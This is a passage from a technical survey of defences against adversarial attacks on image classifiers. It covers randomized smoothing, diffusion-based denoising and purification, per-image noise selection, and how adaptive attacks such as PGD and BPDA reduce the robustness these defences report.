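Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound stays slightly below 1, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, or about 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

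These radii are small compared with the usual perturbation limits. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 could change 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each. An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 can change all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 4 steps, which gives an L2 norm of about 6.1. If every value changes, a certificate at radius 0.5 covers only changes smaller than a third of a step on ImageNet, or 2.3 steps on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at 0.5 is therefore not comparable with robust accuracy at 4/255 or 8/255.

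### Why more noise lowers clean accuracy

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet pictures and smoothed it at the same noise level. Clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 76%, so the losses are roughly 9, 19 and 32 points.

Accuracy falls because noise hides details that f needs, which lowers pA. On the 0–255 scale, the three noise levels have standard deviations of 64, 128 and 255 steps, so individual pixels carry almost no information. A network can still recognise large shapes, because averaging over 100 pixels reduces the noise to a tenth. Suppose a cat's whisker covers 20 pixels and is 60 steps brighter than its background. Averaging along the whisker reduces the noise to about 14 steps at σ = 0.25, so the whisker is easy to detect, but only to 57 steps at σ = 1.0, almost as large as the whisker's contrast.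 Heavy noise destroys small features much as a strong blur does. If another label becomes more common than the correct one, the vote returns the wrong label even without an attack.

Cohen and colleagues add noise during training because unfamiliar input lowers pA further. They found that certified accuracy fell when the training noise level differed from the one in use, and that training with too little noise seemed worse than training with too much.

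Larger images tolerate more noise. Shrinking an image by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the noise. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ and twice the certified radius at the same accuracy. This doesn't help against an L-infinity attacker, because the larger image has four times as many values to perturb, so the L2 norm of the largest allowed perturbation also doubles.

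Noise does not always add robustness. For a two-class linear classifier, Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answers as f, and that R equals the distance to the decision boundary at every noise level, because the fall in pA exactly offsets the rise in σ. Smoothing can help a neural network, whose boundaries are irregular, because the majority of noisy copies outvotes the few that land in a thin region of wrong answers.

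The vote also takes time. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image. The system was correct for 65% of images and abstained on 12% because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it was correct for 69% and abstained on 1%. Certifying an image took 110 seconds. An attacker can also make the system abstain by using a perturbation slightly smaller than R to bring the vote close to a tie, even though the certificate still holds.

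### Denoised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method requires a classifier trained on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and applies the vote to the combined system. The mathematical guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as f. Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser, which adaptive attacks defeated, has no such guarantee.

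The denoiser can learn to reproduce the pixels of the clean image, or to make the classifier give a noisy image the same label as the clean one. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, training on labels alone gave higher certified accuracy than training on pixels alone or on pixels and then labels. If the defender can't compute gradients through the classifier, for example because it belongs to an online service, the denoiser can learn from other classifiers that do the same task.

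The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, both measured at the noise level that certified the most images at that radius.

| Defence | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no denoiser | 12%, 4% | 0%, 0% |
| Denoiser trained with other classifiers | 56%, 31% | 34%, 12% |
| Denoiser trained with this classifier | 60%, 33% | 38%, 14% |
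| Classifier trained on noise, no denoiser | 70%, 52% | 62%, 39% |

The denoiser recovers most of the clean accuracy at the smaller radius, but training the classifier on noise works better at both radii. A denoiser outputs a single clean image, and the classifier can't correct any mistakes in it, whereas a classifier trained on noise can learn directly which features survive the noise. However, a denoiser can be added to a finished classifier without retraining it.

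### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. This is an image generator that learns to recover pictures from many different amounts of noise, so a single model can serve every σ. The model expects the picture to fade as the noise grows:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

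The defender chooses the step t at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ², and multiplies the noisy image by √α_t. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to the range −1 to 1, which doubles σ. A noise level of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.5 and corresponds to α_t = 0.8.

Carlini and colleagues used an existing diffusion model and classifier, BEiT large, without retraining either. The next table compares this combination with Cohen and colleagues' network at the same noise levels on ImageNet.

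| σ | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | ResNet-50 trained on noise | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | ResNet-50 trained on noise | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 1.0 | ResNet-50 trained on noise | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% |
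| 1.0 | Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |

For each radius in the table, the weakest noise that can certify that radius gives the highest accuracy on both measures. A designer who needs protection only up to a radius of 0.5 has no reason to use σ = 1.0.

Much of the improvement comes from the classifier. BEiT was trained on additional images and scores 88.6% without a defence, about 12 points more than an ordinary ResNet-50. The diffusion denoiser lowers BEiT's clean accuracy by 5.8, 11.5 and 28.6 points at the three noise levels. This loss is much smaller than Cohen and colleagues' at σ = 0.25, but only a few points smaller at σ = 1.0.

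Certified accuracy also sets an upper limit on the break-even attack rate that no later attack can raise. If the undefended network gets every attacked image wrong, the loss of 5.8 points and the certified gain of 71.1 points put the limit at 8% for radius 0.5, apart from sampling error. At σ = 1.0 and the same radius, the limit is 36%.

In a CIFAR-10 test without additional training images, an ordinary Wide-ResNet behind the diffusion model had a clean accuracy of 83.8%, 65.8% and 33.2% at the three noise levels. Cohen and colleagues' network, which was trained on noisy images, had 77%, 66% and 47%. The networks differ, but the results suggest that denoising works better than training on noise when noise is low and worse when it is high. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images raised its clean accuracy to 85.9% at σ = 0.25 and 74.5% at σ = 0.5, so part of the loss came from the classifier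 not having been trained on such images.

Carlini and colleagues write that they beat earlier certified defences on ImageNet up to a radius of 2, but their comparison supports this only at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. At 1.5 and 2.0, the best earlier network certified slightly more images, and at 3.0 it certified 23.4%, compared with 13.1% for the diffusion denoiser.

### Invented detail

A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps and adds a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues denoise in a single step instead. At σ = 1.0, this produces blurry pictures that are mostly faithful to the original. The full process produces sharper pictures, but it invents some of the detail, which may belong to another class, so a sharper picture can be harder to classify correctly. Carlini and colleagues suspect that invented detail also explains their weak results at large radii.

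Adding fresh noise during denoising may reduce accuracy more than the number of steps does. With an 18-step sampler that adds no noise, the Wide-ResNet's accuracy at σ = 1.0 rose to 53.8%, from 35.8% with single-step denoising. At σ = 0.25, where less detail is missing, it rose only from 81.3% to 85.0%.

Training on several noise levels also helps. On CIFAR-10 images with noise at σ = 0.5, a model trained only at that level reached 60.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the full range reached 72.3%. This may explain part of the advantage over the denoisers in *Denoised Smoothing*, each trained on one noise level.

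*DensePure* (2022) denoises each noisy copy several times with different random choices and takes a majority vote. More votes gave higher certified accuracy, with little gain after about 40. More denoising steps helped with voting but did harm without it. This fits the idea that the denoiser invents detail, because invented details that differ between runs tend to cancel in a vote. With a Wide-ResNet, *DensePure* reports higher certified accuracy than Carlini and colleagues achieved with a stronger classifier, except on CIFAR-10 at radius 0, which is clean accuracy.

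### Diffusion purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, dropped the certificate and aimed at the larger perturbations that researchers use to test adversarial training. Their defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image once, removes it with the full diffusion process and classifies the result. The noising step is the same as before, except that time runs from 0 to 1 and stops at the purification time t*:

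x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · noise

Here α(t) starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The model then works backwards from t* to 0. If Δ is the length of a time step and β is the rate at which the process adds noise at that time, each step is

x ← x + ½ · β · Δ · (x + 2 · s(x, t)) + √(β · Δ) · fresh noise

The network outputs s(x, t), an estimate of the direction in which an image with this much noise becomes more probable. Repeatedly following this estimate turns the noisy image into one that resembles the training data.

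The next table shows how t* affects a picture. It uses the 1,000-step noise schedule from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), so t* = 0.1 corresponds to 100 steps.

| Purification time t* | Share of the picture's contrast that remains | Standard deviation of the noise, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 41 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 99 |

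Nie and colleagues support the design with two theorems. One shows that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. The other limits the distance between the purified image and the clean one:

distance ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

C₁ and C₂ don't depend on t*, but γ grows as t* does, so more noise allows more damage to the picture. The perturbation size ‖δ‖ stays in the formula whatever t* is. The bound therefore shows why too much noise is harmful, but not how much noise is enough.

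The noise added at t* = 0.1 doesn't erase the effect of an 8-step perturbation on the image as a whole, even though the noise is typically much larger at any single value. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.74, while the noise is equivalent to σ = 0.17, so the attacked and clean images are about ten standard deviations apart in the direction of the perturbation. Anyone who knew the perturbation could still detect it by combining all 3,072 values. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 copies could certify a radius of only about 0.65 at this noise level, so the evidence for DiffPure's protection at 8/255 comes from tests rather than proof.

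### Choosing the purification time

When Nie and colleagues varied t* on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose. As with a blur, robust accuracy rose and then fell, because too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much changes the object. The best t* was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. It was highest for an attack that shifts pixels to new positions instead of changing their colours.

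Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40% against a BPDA attack that averaged over the defence's randomness. On these figures, the higher t* gives better overall accuracy only if attackers have perturbed more than about a third of the inputs.

The effect of added noise on clean accuracy also depends on the task. For a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces, Nie and colleagues found that raising t* from 0.4 to 0.5 barely changed clean accuracy (93.87% and 93.77%). Glasses are large relative to the picture, so they survive noise that would destroy most CIFAR-10 objects. On ImageNet, with t* = 0.15, a ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 67.79%, about 8 points lower than without the defence.

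Nie and colleagues also removed the fresh noise from the reverse process. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They take this as evidence that randomness is a real source of robustness. The same result would be likely if randomness was hindering the attack, and later tests support this explanation.

### Stronger attacks on diffusion purification

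An attacker who wants the exact gradient has to backpropagate through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs them by solving a second equation. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but in practice the gradient's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

Lee and Kim used a simpler approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can compute ordinary gradients through a shorter reverse process that fits in memory, then use them against the full defence. Lee and Kim used these gradients in 200 steps of PGD, averaging each gradient over 20 random runs.

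The table shows their results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Nie and colleagues' clean accuracy of 89.02% applies to every row.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD, gradients from the adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, gradients from the shorter process | 63.60% |
| PGD, gradients from the shorter process | 46.84% |

BPDA had broken most of the early filters but was the weakest attack here, probably because its approximation is poor for a defence that rebuilds much of the picture. AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD, so a good AutoAttack score is not enough to show that a randomised defence of this kind is robust.

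These results change how DiffPure compares with adversarial training. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, DiffPure originally appeared better on both measures than an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, which had 87.50% clean accuracy and 65.24% robust accuracy. With 46.84% robust accuracy, DiffPure is 1.5 points better on clean images but 18 points worse under attack. An ordinary network of this type scores about 95% on clean images and close to zero at this perturbation limit. On these figures, DiffPure is not the most accurate of the three at any attack rate. The ordinary network has the highest overall accuracy up to an attack rate of about 10%, and the adversarially trained network has the highest above that.

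DiffPure was much more robust to small L2 perturbations. At a limit of 0.5, Lee and Kim measured an accuracy of 79.45% under PGD and 81.70% under AutoAttack, close to that of the best adversarially trained networks of the time. DiffPure also requires no retraining, and Nie and colleagues found it more robust than adversarial training against kinds of attack not used in that training. But they measured that advantage with the adjoint method, so it may be smaller than it looked.

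Robust accuracy fell even further for GDMP, a related defence, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. GDMP adds noise gradually and, according to *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), guides the reverse process to restore the image. If the guidance comes from the attacked image, it may also restore part of the perturbation.

*ADBM* (2024) reports a further drop in DiffPure's robust accuracy. Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29%, which fell to 51.13% under Lee and Kim's procedure and to 45.83% under a stronger attack built on the same ideas. The second drop is much smaller than the first, which suggests that the measurements may be approaching the true value, though a better attack could still lower them. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says these defences are difficult to test because they are internally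 random and computing full gradients takes a lot of computation.

### Using more noise without losing the object

Lee and Kim varied the noising step from 30 to 300 of the 1,000 steps and again found that clean accuracy fell as the noise increased. They then proposed purifying the image in several rounds with a gradually changing amount of noise, and reported a large gain in robustness under their own attack. The repeated rounds take time. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) measured 47 seconds per ImageNet picture for an eight-round version, compared with 4 seconds for DiffPure.

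Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier defences used too little noise because their designers feared damaging the picture. They call this damage "purification error", meaning that the model returns a clean picture of the wrong class. A simplified version of their example has two kinds of image, at −1 and +1 on a line, and a denoiser that moves each noisy point to the nearer of the two. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves an image from +1 past zero, and so into the wrong class, 2% of the time, compared with 16% for a standard deviation of 1.

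NADD adds more noise in both directions and uses a correction to keep the result near the original. The correction aims for a ring around the original image, with a minimum and a maximum distance:

- The maximum distance stops the model from drifting to a different object.
- The minimum distance keeps the result away from the image that the attacker submitted, which usually lies close to a decision boundary.

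The deployed defence can measure these distances only from the image it receives, which may already be perturbed. A tight maximum would therefore preserve more of a clean image but also keep an attacked image closer to the attacker's version.

The method needs only 29 steps and about 1 second per ImageNet image. Because the process is short, an attacker can compute full gradients, which makes adaptive testing more reliable than for DiffPure. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 2.07 percentage points above the best earlier result in their comparison.

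They describe this as a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison has 62.12% robust accuracy at the same limit and 78.80% clean accuracy. AutoAttack may also overstate NADD's robustness. In Lee and Kim's tests on CIFAR-10, replacing it with PGD lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by almost 17 points, so a PGD result with full gradients and averaging would allow a better comparison of NADD with other defences.

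## Adjusting the strength to each image

A single filter setting is a compromise, because an attacked image may need heavy smoothing before the classifier labels it correctly, while a clean image needs none and usually just loses detail. In a test by Tang and colleagues, choosing the best strength for each attacked image in hindsight would have raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points.

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem in DiffPure. The classifier labelled one CIFAR-10 dog a frog after the usual 100 noising steps, but labelled it correctly after 60. The attack on another image was so effective that 100 steps were too few.

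A working system doesn't have the true label, so it needs a rule or network, called a selector, that sets the smoothing strength from the image alone.

### Strength from image entropy

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, set the strength from the image's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. A uniform grey image has an entropy of 0, and an image that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. For colour images, the entropy is the average over the three channels.

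Their system flags an image as attacked if filtering changes its label. In early tests, no single filter worked for both handwritten digits and photographs. Rounding to two brightness levels caught 94% of attacked digits and falsely flagged about 1% of clean ones. On ImageNet photographs, the same rounding falsely flagged roughly 70% of clean images, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Six levels reduced that to about 8%, but caught only 7% of attacked digits. Liang and colleagues therefore chose these settings:

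| Entropy | Brightness levels | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 2 | no |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | no |
| Above 5 | 6 | yes |

The blur averages pixels in a cross seven pixels wide and high. To limit the damage, the filter keeps either the blurred or the unblurred version of each rounded pixel, whichever is closer to the original value.

In static tests with FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks, the system caught 95.0% of attacked images and changed the label of 2.13% of clean ones. That second figure is low partly because most of the test images were digits. The system changed the label of 1.0% of clean digits and 6.9% of clean photographs. The filter restored the right label for 94% of the attacked images it caught, but the rate was lower for photographs under stronger attack. Against FGSM at 2/255 on GoogLeNet, it restored the right label for 59% of all successfully attacked images.

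The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the method suits only small perturbations. The results support this, since doubling the FGSM limit from 1/255 to 2/255 lowered the share of attacked photographs detected from 90% to 79%. Entropy seems to differ more between digits and photographs than from one photograph to another, so adjusting the strength to each image may help little in a system that receives only photographs.

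Liang and colleagues also tested an adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack that searched for images the classifier mislabelled in the same way before and after filtering. It succeeded on 67.37% of 1,000 digits. An attack that also used an approximate gradient through the filter, as BPDA does, might succeed more often.

The attacker can also change the entropy. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a digit image are pure black, and the attacker spreads them evenly over the values 0 to 8. If no other pixels have those values, entropy rises by 0.8 · log₂ 9, or about 2.5 bits. That can make the defence use four brightness levels instead of two, which is a weaker filter.

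### Filtering only when a detector fires

A detector can also limit filtering to the images it flags as adversarial. Suppose that filtering every image lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 85% and raises robust accuracy from 5% to 50%. If the detector wrongly flags 4% of clean images, and those images suffer the average loss of 5 points, overall clean accuracy falls by only 0.2 points.

That assumption may be too favourable, because falsely flagged images are often unusual. One of Liang and colleagues' false alarms was a picture of mixed fruit that GoogLeNet labelled "pineapple" with only 20% confidence. Filtering changed the label to "lemon". If filtering lowered accuracy on flagged clean images by 20 points, the average loss across all clean images would be 0.8 points.

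Comparing labels before and after filtering, as Liang and colleagues do, can't reduce the loss of clean accuracy in this way. If the labels agree, the filtered and unfiltered answers are the same, and if they disagree, the system returns the filtered answer, so the result is the same as filtering every image. A useful detector has to rely on evidence other than whether the labels agree.

An attacked image that evades the detector gets no protection. If the detector in the example catches 90% of attacked images, and those it catches are typical of all attacked images, robust accuracy is 0.9 · 50% + 0.1 · 5% = 45.5%. If an adaptive attacker reduces the detection rate to 10%, robust accuracy falls to 9.5%.

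According to Liang and colleagues, a 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to defeat all seven detectors that had shown some success against attackers unaware of them. One of the seven used a 3×3 filter.

### Purification time from a diffusion model

SSNI, a method by Sun and colleagues, sets the purification time for each image using its score norm. The score is a vector, a diffusion model's estimate of the direction in which the image becomes more probable, and the norm is its length. The norm tends to be small for images that resemble the training data. On CIFAR-10, it grew as Sun and colleagues increased the perturbation from 0 to 8/255.

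The defence works as follows:

1. Add several small amounts of noise to the image and average the resulting scores.
2. Compute the length n(x) of the averaged score.
3. Convert n(x) into a number of noising steps t(x).
4. Add that much noise, remove it with the diffusion model and classify the result.

The averaging in step 1 matters. When Sun and colleagues used the score at a single noise level, clean accuracy still improved but robust accuracy fell. For step 3, their main version uses an S-shaped curve:

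t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(n(x) − μ)/τ))

Here t* is the usual setting shared by all images, μ is the average score norm of 5,000 clean images, and τ controls how sharply the strength changes. The constant b allows some images to get more noise than t*. With t* = 100, τ = 20 and b = 0, an image with a score norm of μ gets 50 steps. An image with a norm 20 higher gets 73, and one with a norm 20 lower gets 27.

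Sun and colleagues added SSNI to three purification methods: DiffPure, GDMP, and the repeated purification of Lee and Kim. The table shows accuracy without and with SSNI under adaptive PGD, with each gradient averaged over 20 random runs. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure | 89.71% → 93.29% | 47.98% → 48.63% |
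| CIFAR-10, GDMP | 92.45% → 94.08% | 36.72% → 40.95% |
| CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim | 90.10% → 93.55% | 56.05% → 56.45% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure | 68.23% → 70.25% | 30.34% → 33.66% |
| ImageNet, GDMP | 74.22% → 75.07% | 0.39% → 5.21% |
| ImageNet, Lee and Kim | 70.18% → 72.69% | 42.45% → 43.48% |

The improvement in clean accuracy is the more convincing result. On CIFAR-10, SSNI reduces DiffPure's loss of clean accuracy from roughly 5 points to 2. The smaller gains in robust accuracy could be chance, because each test used only 512 images and a gain of 0.65 points is about three images.

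Giving every image less noise would also raise clean accuracy, but probably with a greater loss of robustness. In Nie and colleagues' test, using a shorter purification time for every image raised clean accuracy by 2 points but lowered accuracy under BPDA by 4. SSNI raised clean accuracy by 3.6 points and left accuracy under BPDA almost unchanged, at 82.10% compared with 81.90%.

SSNI also makes DiffPure more competitive with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with SSNI has higher overall accuracy than both an ordinary network and Nie and colleagues' adversarially trained network when attackers have perturbed between about 3% and 26% of the inputs. Below that range the ordinary network is more accurate, and above it the adversarially trained network is. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison still has higher clean and robust accuracy than DiffPure with SSNI.

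Measuring the score increased the time DiffPure took to purify a CIFAR-10 image from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds, and an ImageNet image from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds.

An attacker could also target the selector. The number of steps is a whole number, so ordinary gradients give the attacker little information about how to lower it. An attack that only tries to change the label may therefore miss perturbations that keep the score norm low and leave the defence with too little noise. Adding a penalty for high score norms to the attack's loss would test for this weakness.

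The later *MANI-Pure* (2025) distributes noise according to the strength of each frequency. It describes SSNI and similar strategies as "largely fixed or heuristic" because they ignore how the perturbation is spread over frequencies. Sample-specific noise has also reached audio research, where *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) discusses SSNI as a step beyond a shared purification level. NADD, a 2026 image defence by Nguyen and colleagues, still uses a preset amount of noise rather than adapting it to each image.

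### A learned noise level

Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, train a neural network to choose the noise level σ for randomized smoothing. The selector learns to minimise

(1 − λ) · classification loss + λ · d · [½(σ/σₜ)² − ½ − log(σ/σₜ)]

where d is the number of pixel values and σₜ is a target noise level. Without the second term, the selector would tend to choose too little noise, because clean training images are easier to classify that way. The second term is zero when σ equals σₜ and grows as they move apart.

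A low λ favours clean accuracy and a high λ favours robustness. During training, Hase and colleagues choose a new random λ for each batch and give it to the selector as an input, so the user can change the balance later without retraining.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with a small network made up mainly of four convolutional layers. When PGD targeted only the classifier, choosing σ for each image gave better clean accuracy than a fixed σ, and also better robust accuracy at suitable values of λ. But when PGD could also use the selector's gradients, robust accuracy dropped sharply for the version with an unprotected selector.

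To protect the selector, Hase and colleagues run it on many noisy copies of the image and use the median of the noise levels it returns, because a few extreme values can't move a median far. This lowered clean accuracy slightly, but the system did better than fixed noise on both measures under a 500-step attack on the selector and classifier together. They report these accuracies only in graphs, and the small network limits how far the result applies to current classifiers.

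### Earlier adaptive defences under attack

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that adjust the image or the network for each input. None was significantly more robust than good classifiers without such adjustments, and four weakened the robust classifier they were meant to protect.

Two of the defences closely resemble the methods above. Shi and colleagues (2020) clean an image by changing it until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies. They try eleven limits on the size of the change and keep the result with the best agreement, so each image gets its own strength. Yoon and colleagues (2021) add noise and remove it with a score network, using a step size that adapts to the image. A third defence, AID-purifier, changes the image until a detector rates it less likely to be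 adversarial.

| Defence | Robust accuracy its designers reported | Robust accuracy on re-testing | Classifier without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |

All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Shi and colleagues tested their defence with FGSM images made for the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues instead attacked the whole defence, running BPDA for 1,000 steps and averaging the gradients at the intermediate images that the cleaning process produces. The defence took 518 times as long as the classifier alone to classify an image.

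Croce and colleagues did not need BPDA to attack Yoon and colleagues' defence because they could compute exact gradients, and they averaged 200 of these at each step. The defence still provided a substantial gain, though less than half of what its designers had reported.

Some of the inflated results arose because the AutoAttack software, by default, returns the original image when the attack fails or the classifier is already wrong. Designers who ran AutoAttack on a robust classifier and then fed the results to their defence were therefore testing it mostly on clean images. For one defence built on a classifier with 53.9% robust accuracy, this method gave a robust accuracy of 60.9%. With perturbed versions of all the images, accuracy was 52.2%, lower than without the defence.

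Croce and colleagues still consider adaptive defences promising. SSNI and the variational method came later, and their designers tested both with adaptive attacks. SSNI's evaluation uses PGD with averaged gradients, a much stronger test than those Shi and colleagues used. Hase and colleagues go further in one respect by attacking the selector directly and showing what happens when it has no protection.

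### Certifying noise that depends on the image

The proof of the certified radius in randomized smoothing assumes that the clean and attacked images receive noise of the same strength, σ. If a selector sets σ from the image, the attacker's change to the image may also change σ. The votes on the clean image then no longer bound the votes on the attacked one, so the usual radius is invalid.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, show that even a small change in σ can be a problem. For example, suppose a clean CIFAR-10 image gets σ = 0.5 and an attacked copy gets σ = 0.45. An image has 3,072 values, so the L2 norm of the noise is nearly always close to σ · √3,072. That is about 27.7 for the clean image and 24.9 for the attacked one, with standard deviations of only about 0.35 and 0.32. The two sets of noisy copies therefore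 barely overlap, and a worst-case classifier could label the first set correctly and the second incorrectly, even if the attacker had hardly changed the image.

The next table gives the lowest ratio of the attacked image's σ to the clean image's that still allows certification under this worst-case reasoning. Here, pA is the share of noisy copies that get the most common label.

| Dataset | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.999 |
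|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.994 |

On ImageNet, σ can't fall by more than 0.6% even when 99.9% of the copies agree. Larger perturbations require the two noise levels to be even closer. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that earlier certificates for input-dependent noise lacked a valid proof, and they derived a valid method that changes σ very gradually. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), this method brought no notable improvement in certified accuracy over fixed noise. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same objection to later input-dependent methods.

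Hase and colleagues avoid comparing two noise levels. Their certification works as follows:

1. Choose the largest perturbation to certify, D, measured in L2.
2. Use the median's resistance to small changes to find the lowest and highest σ that the selector could choose under any perturbation up to D.
3. Certify the clean image separately at every σ in that range.
4. If the label is always correct, keep the smallest of the radii, up to a maximum of D. Otherwise, set the radius to zero.

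For step 2, suppose the selector's noisy copies have a noise level of 0.25 and D is 0.1. The median after an attack must then lie between the 34th and 66th percentiles of the noise levels that the selector returns for noisy copies of the clean image. The clean image has already passed the test at every σ the attacker can cause, so the usual proof applies.

Hase and colleagues tested only three noise levels, the lowest, the median and the highest in the range. They describe the results as approximate because a level in between could in principle fail. To keep the range narrow, they limited the selector's output, for example to between 0.16 and 0.24 for one network.

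Choosing σ for each image gave higher certified accuracy than fixed noise if the attacker couldn't influence the selector. When the certificate also covered attacks on the selector, certified accuracy was close to fixed noise at small radii and lower at larger ones. The method's advantage is therefore limited to its results against the attacks tested.

### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

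Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, adjust the protection without filtering the image. Despite its name, adaptive smoothing smooths predictions, not pictures. It runs an accurate but fragile classifier g and a robust classifier r on the same image and mixes their probabilities for each label:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · g(x) + α · r(x)

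The system uses only the accurate classifier when α = 0 and only the robust one when α = 1. In the following invented example, α is 0.8 and both images show a dog. The first image is clean and the second is attacked.

| Image | Accurate classifier: dog, wolf | Robust classifier: dog, wolf | Mixture: dog, wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99%, 1% | 35%, 40% | 48%, 32% |
| Attacked | 0%, 100% | 55%, 25% | 44%, 40% |

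The robust classifier gets the clean image wrong, but with low enough confidence that the accurate classifier's prediction overrides it. Its confidence on the attacked image is high enough to override the accurate classifier. The method depends on the robust classifier being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

Bai and colleagues prove that no allowed perturbation can change the mixture's answer if α is at least one half and the robust classifier's top label leads every other label by at least (1 − α)/α under all such perturbations. At α = 0.8, the required lead is 25 percentage points. The proof holds even if the attacker controls the accurate classifier completely.

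A fixed α is a compromise, much like a fixed filter strength, so Bai and colleagues adapt an attack detector to set α for each image. They prove that an ideal selector could make the system correct whenever either classifier is correct. But the proof uses the true label to choose α, so it doesn't show how to build such a selector.

On CIFAR-100, their system reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. At the time of submission, its clean accuracy was ten points higher than any listed model's on RobustBench for this task, and only one listed model was more robust. AutoAttack had access to gradients through the whole system, including the selector. Bai and colleagues also designed a version of the attack with an extra loss term that lowers α, shifting the system towards the fragile classifier, and used such attacks in training.

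This answers the objection about attacks on the selector more strongly than most earlier defences did. The system has no random steps and its gradients are exact, so ordinary attacks work properly on it. But Bai and colleagues claim robustness only against the types of attack used to train the selector, and they note that detectors may fail against other types.

A lower limit on α offers protection that doesn't depend on the selector. If α is always at least 0.8, an attacker who completely controls the selector still can't overturn an answer that the robust classifier gives with a margin of more than 25 points. A designer can set a minimum strength for a filter in the same way, but every clean image then gets at least that much filtering.
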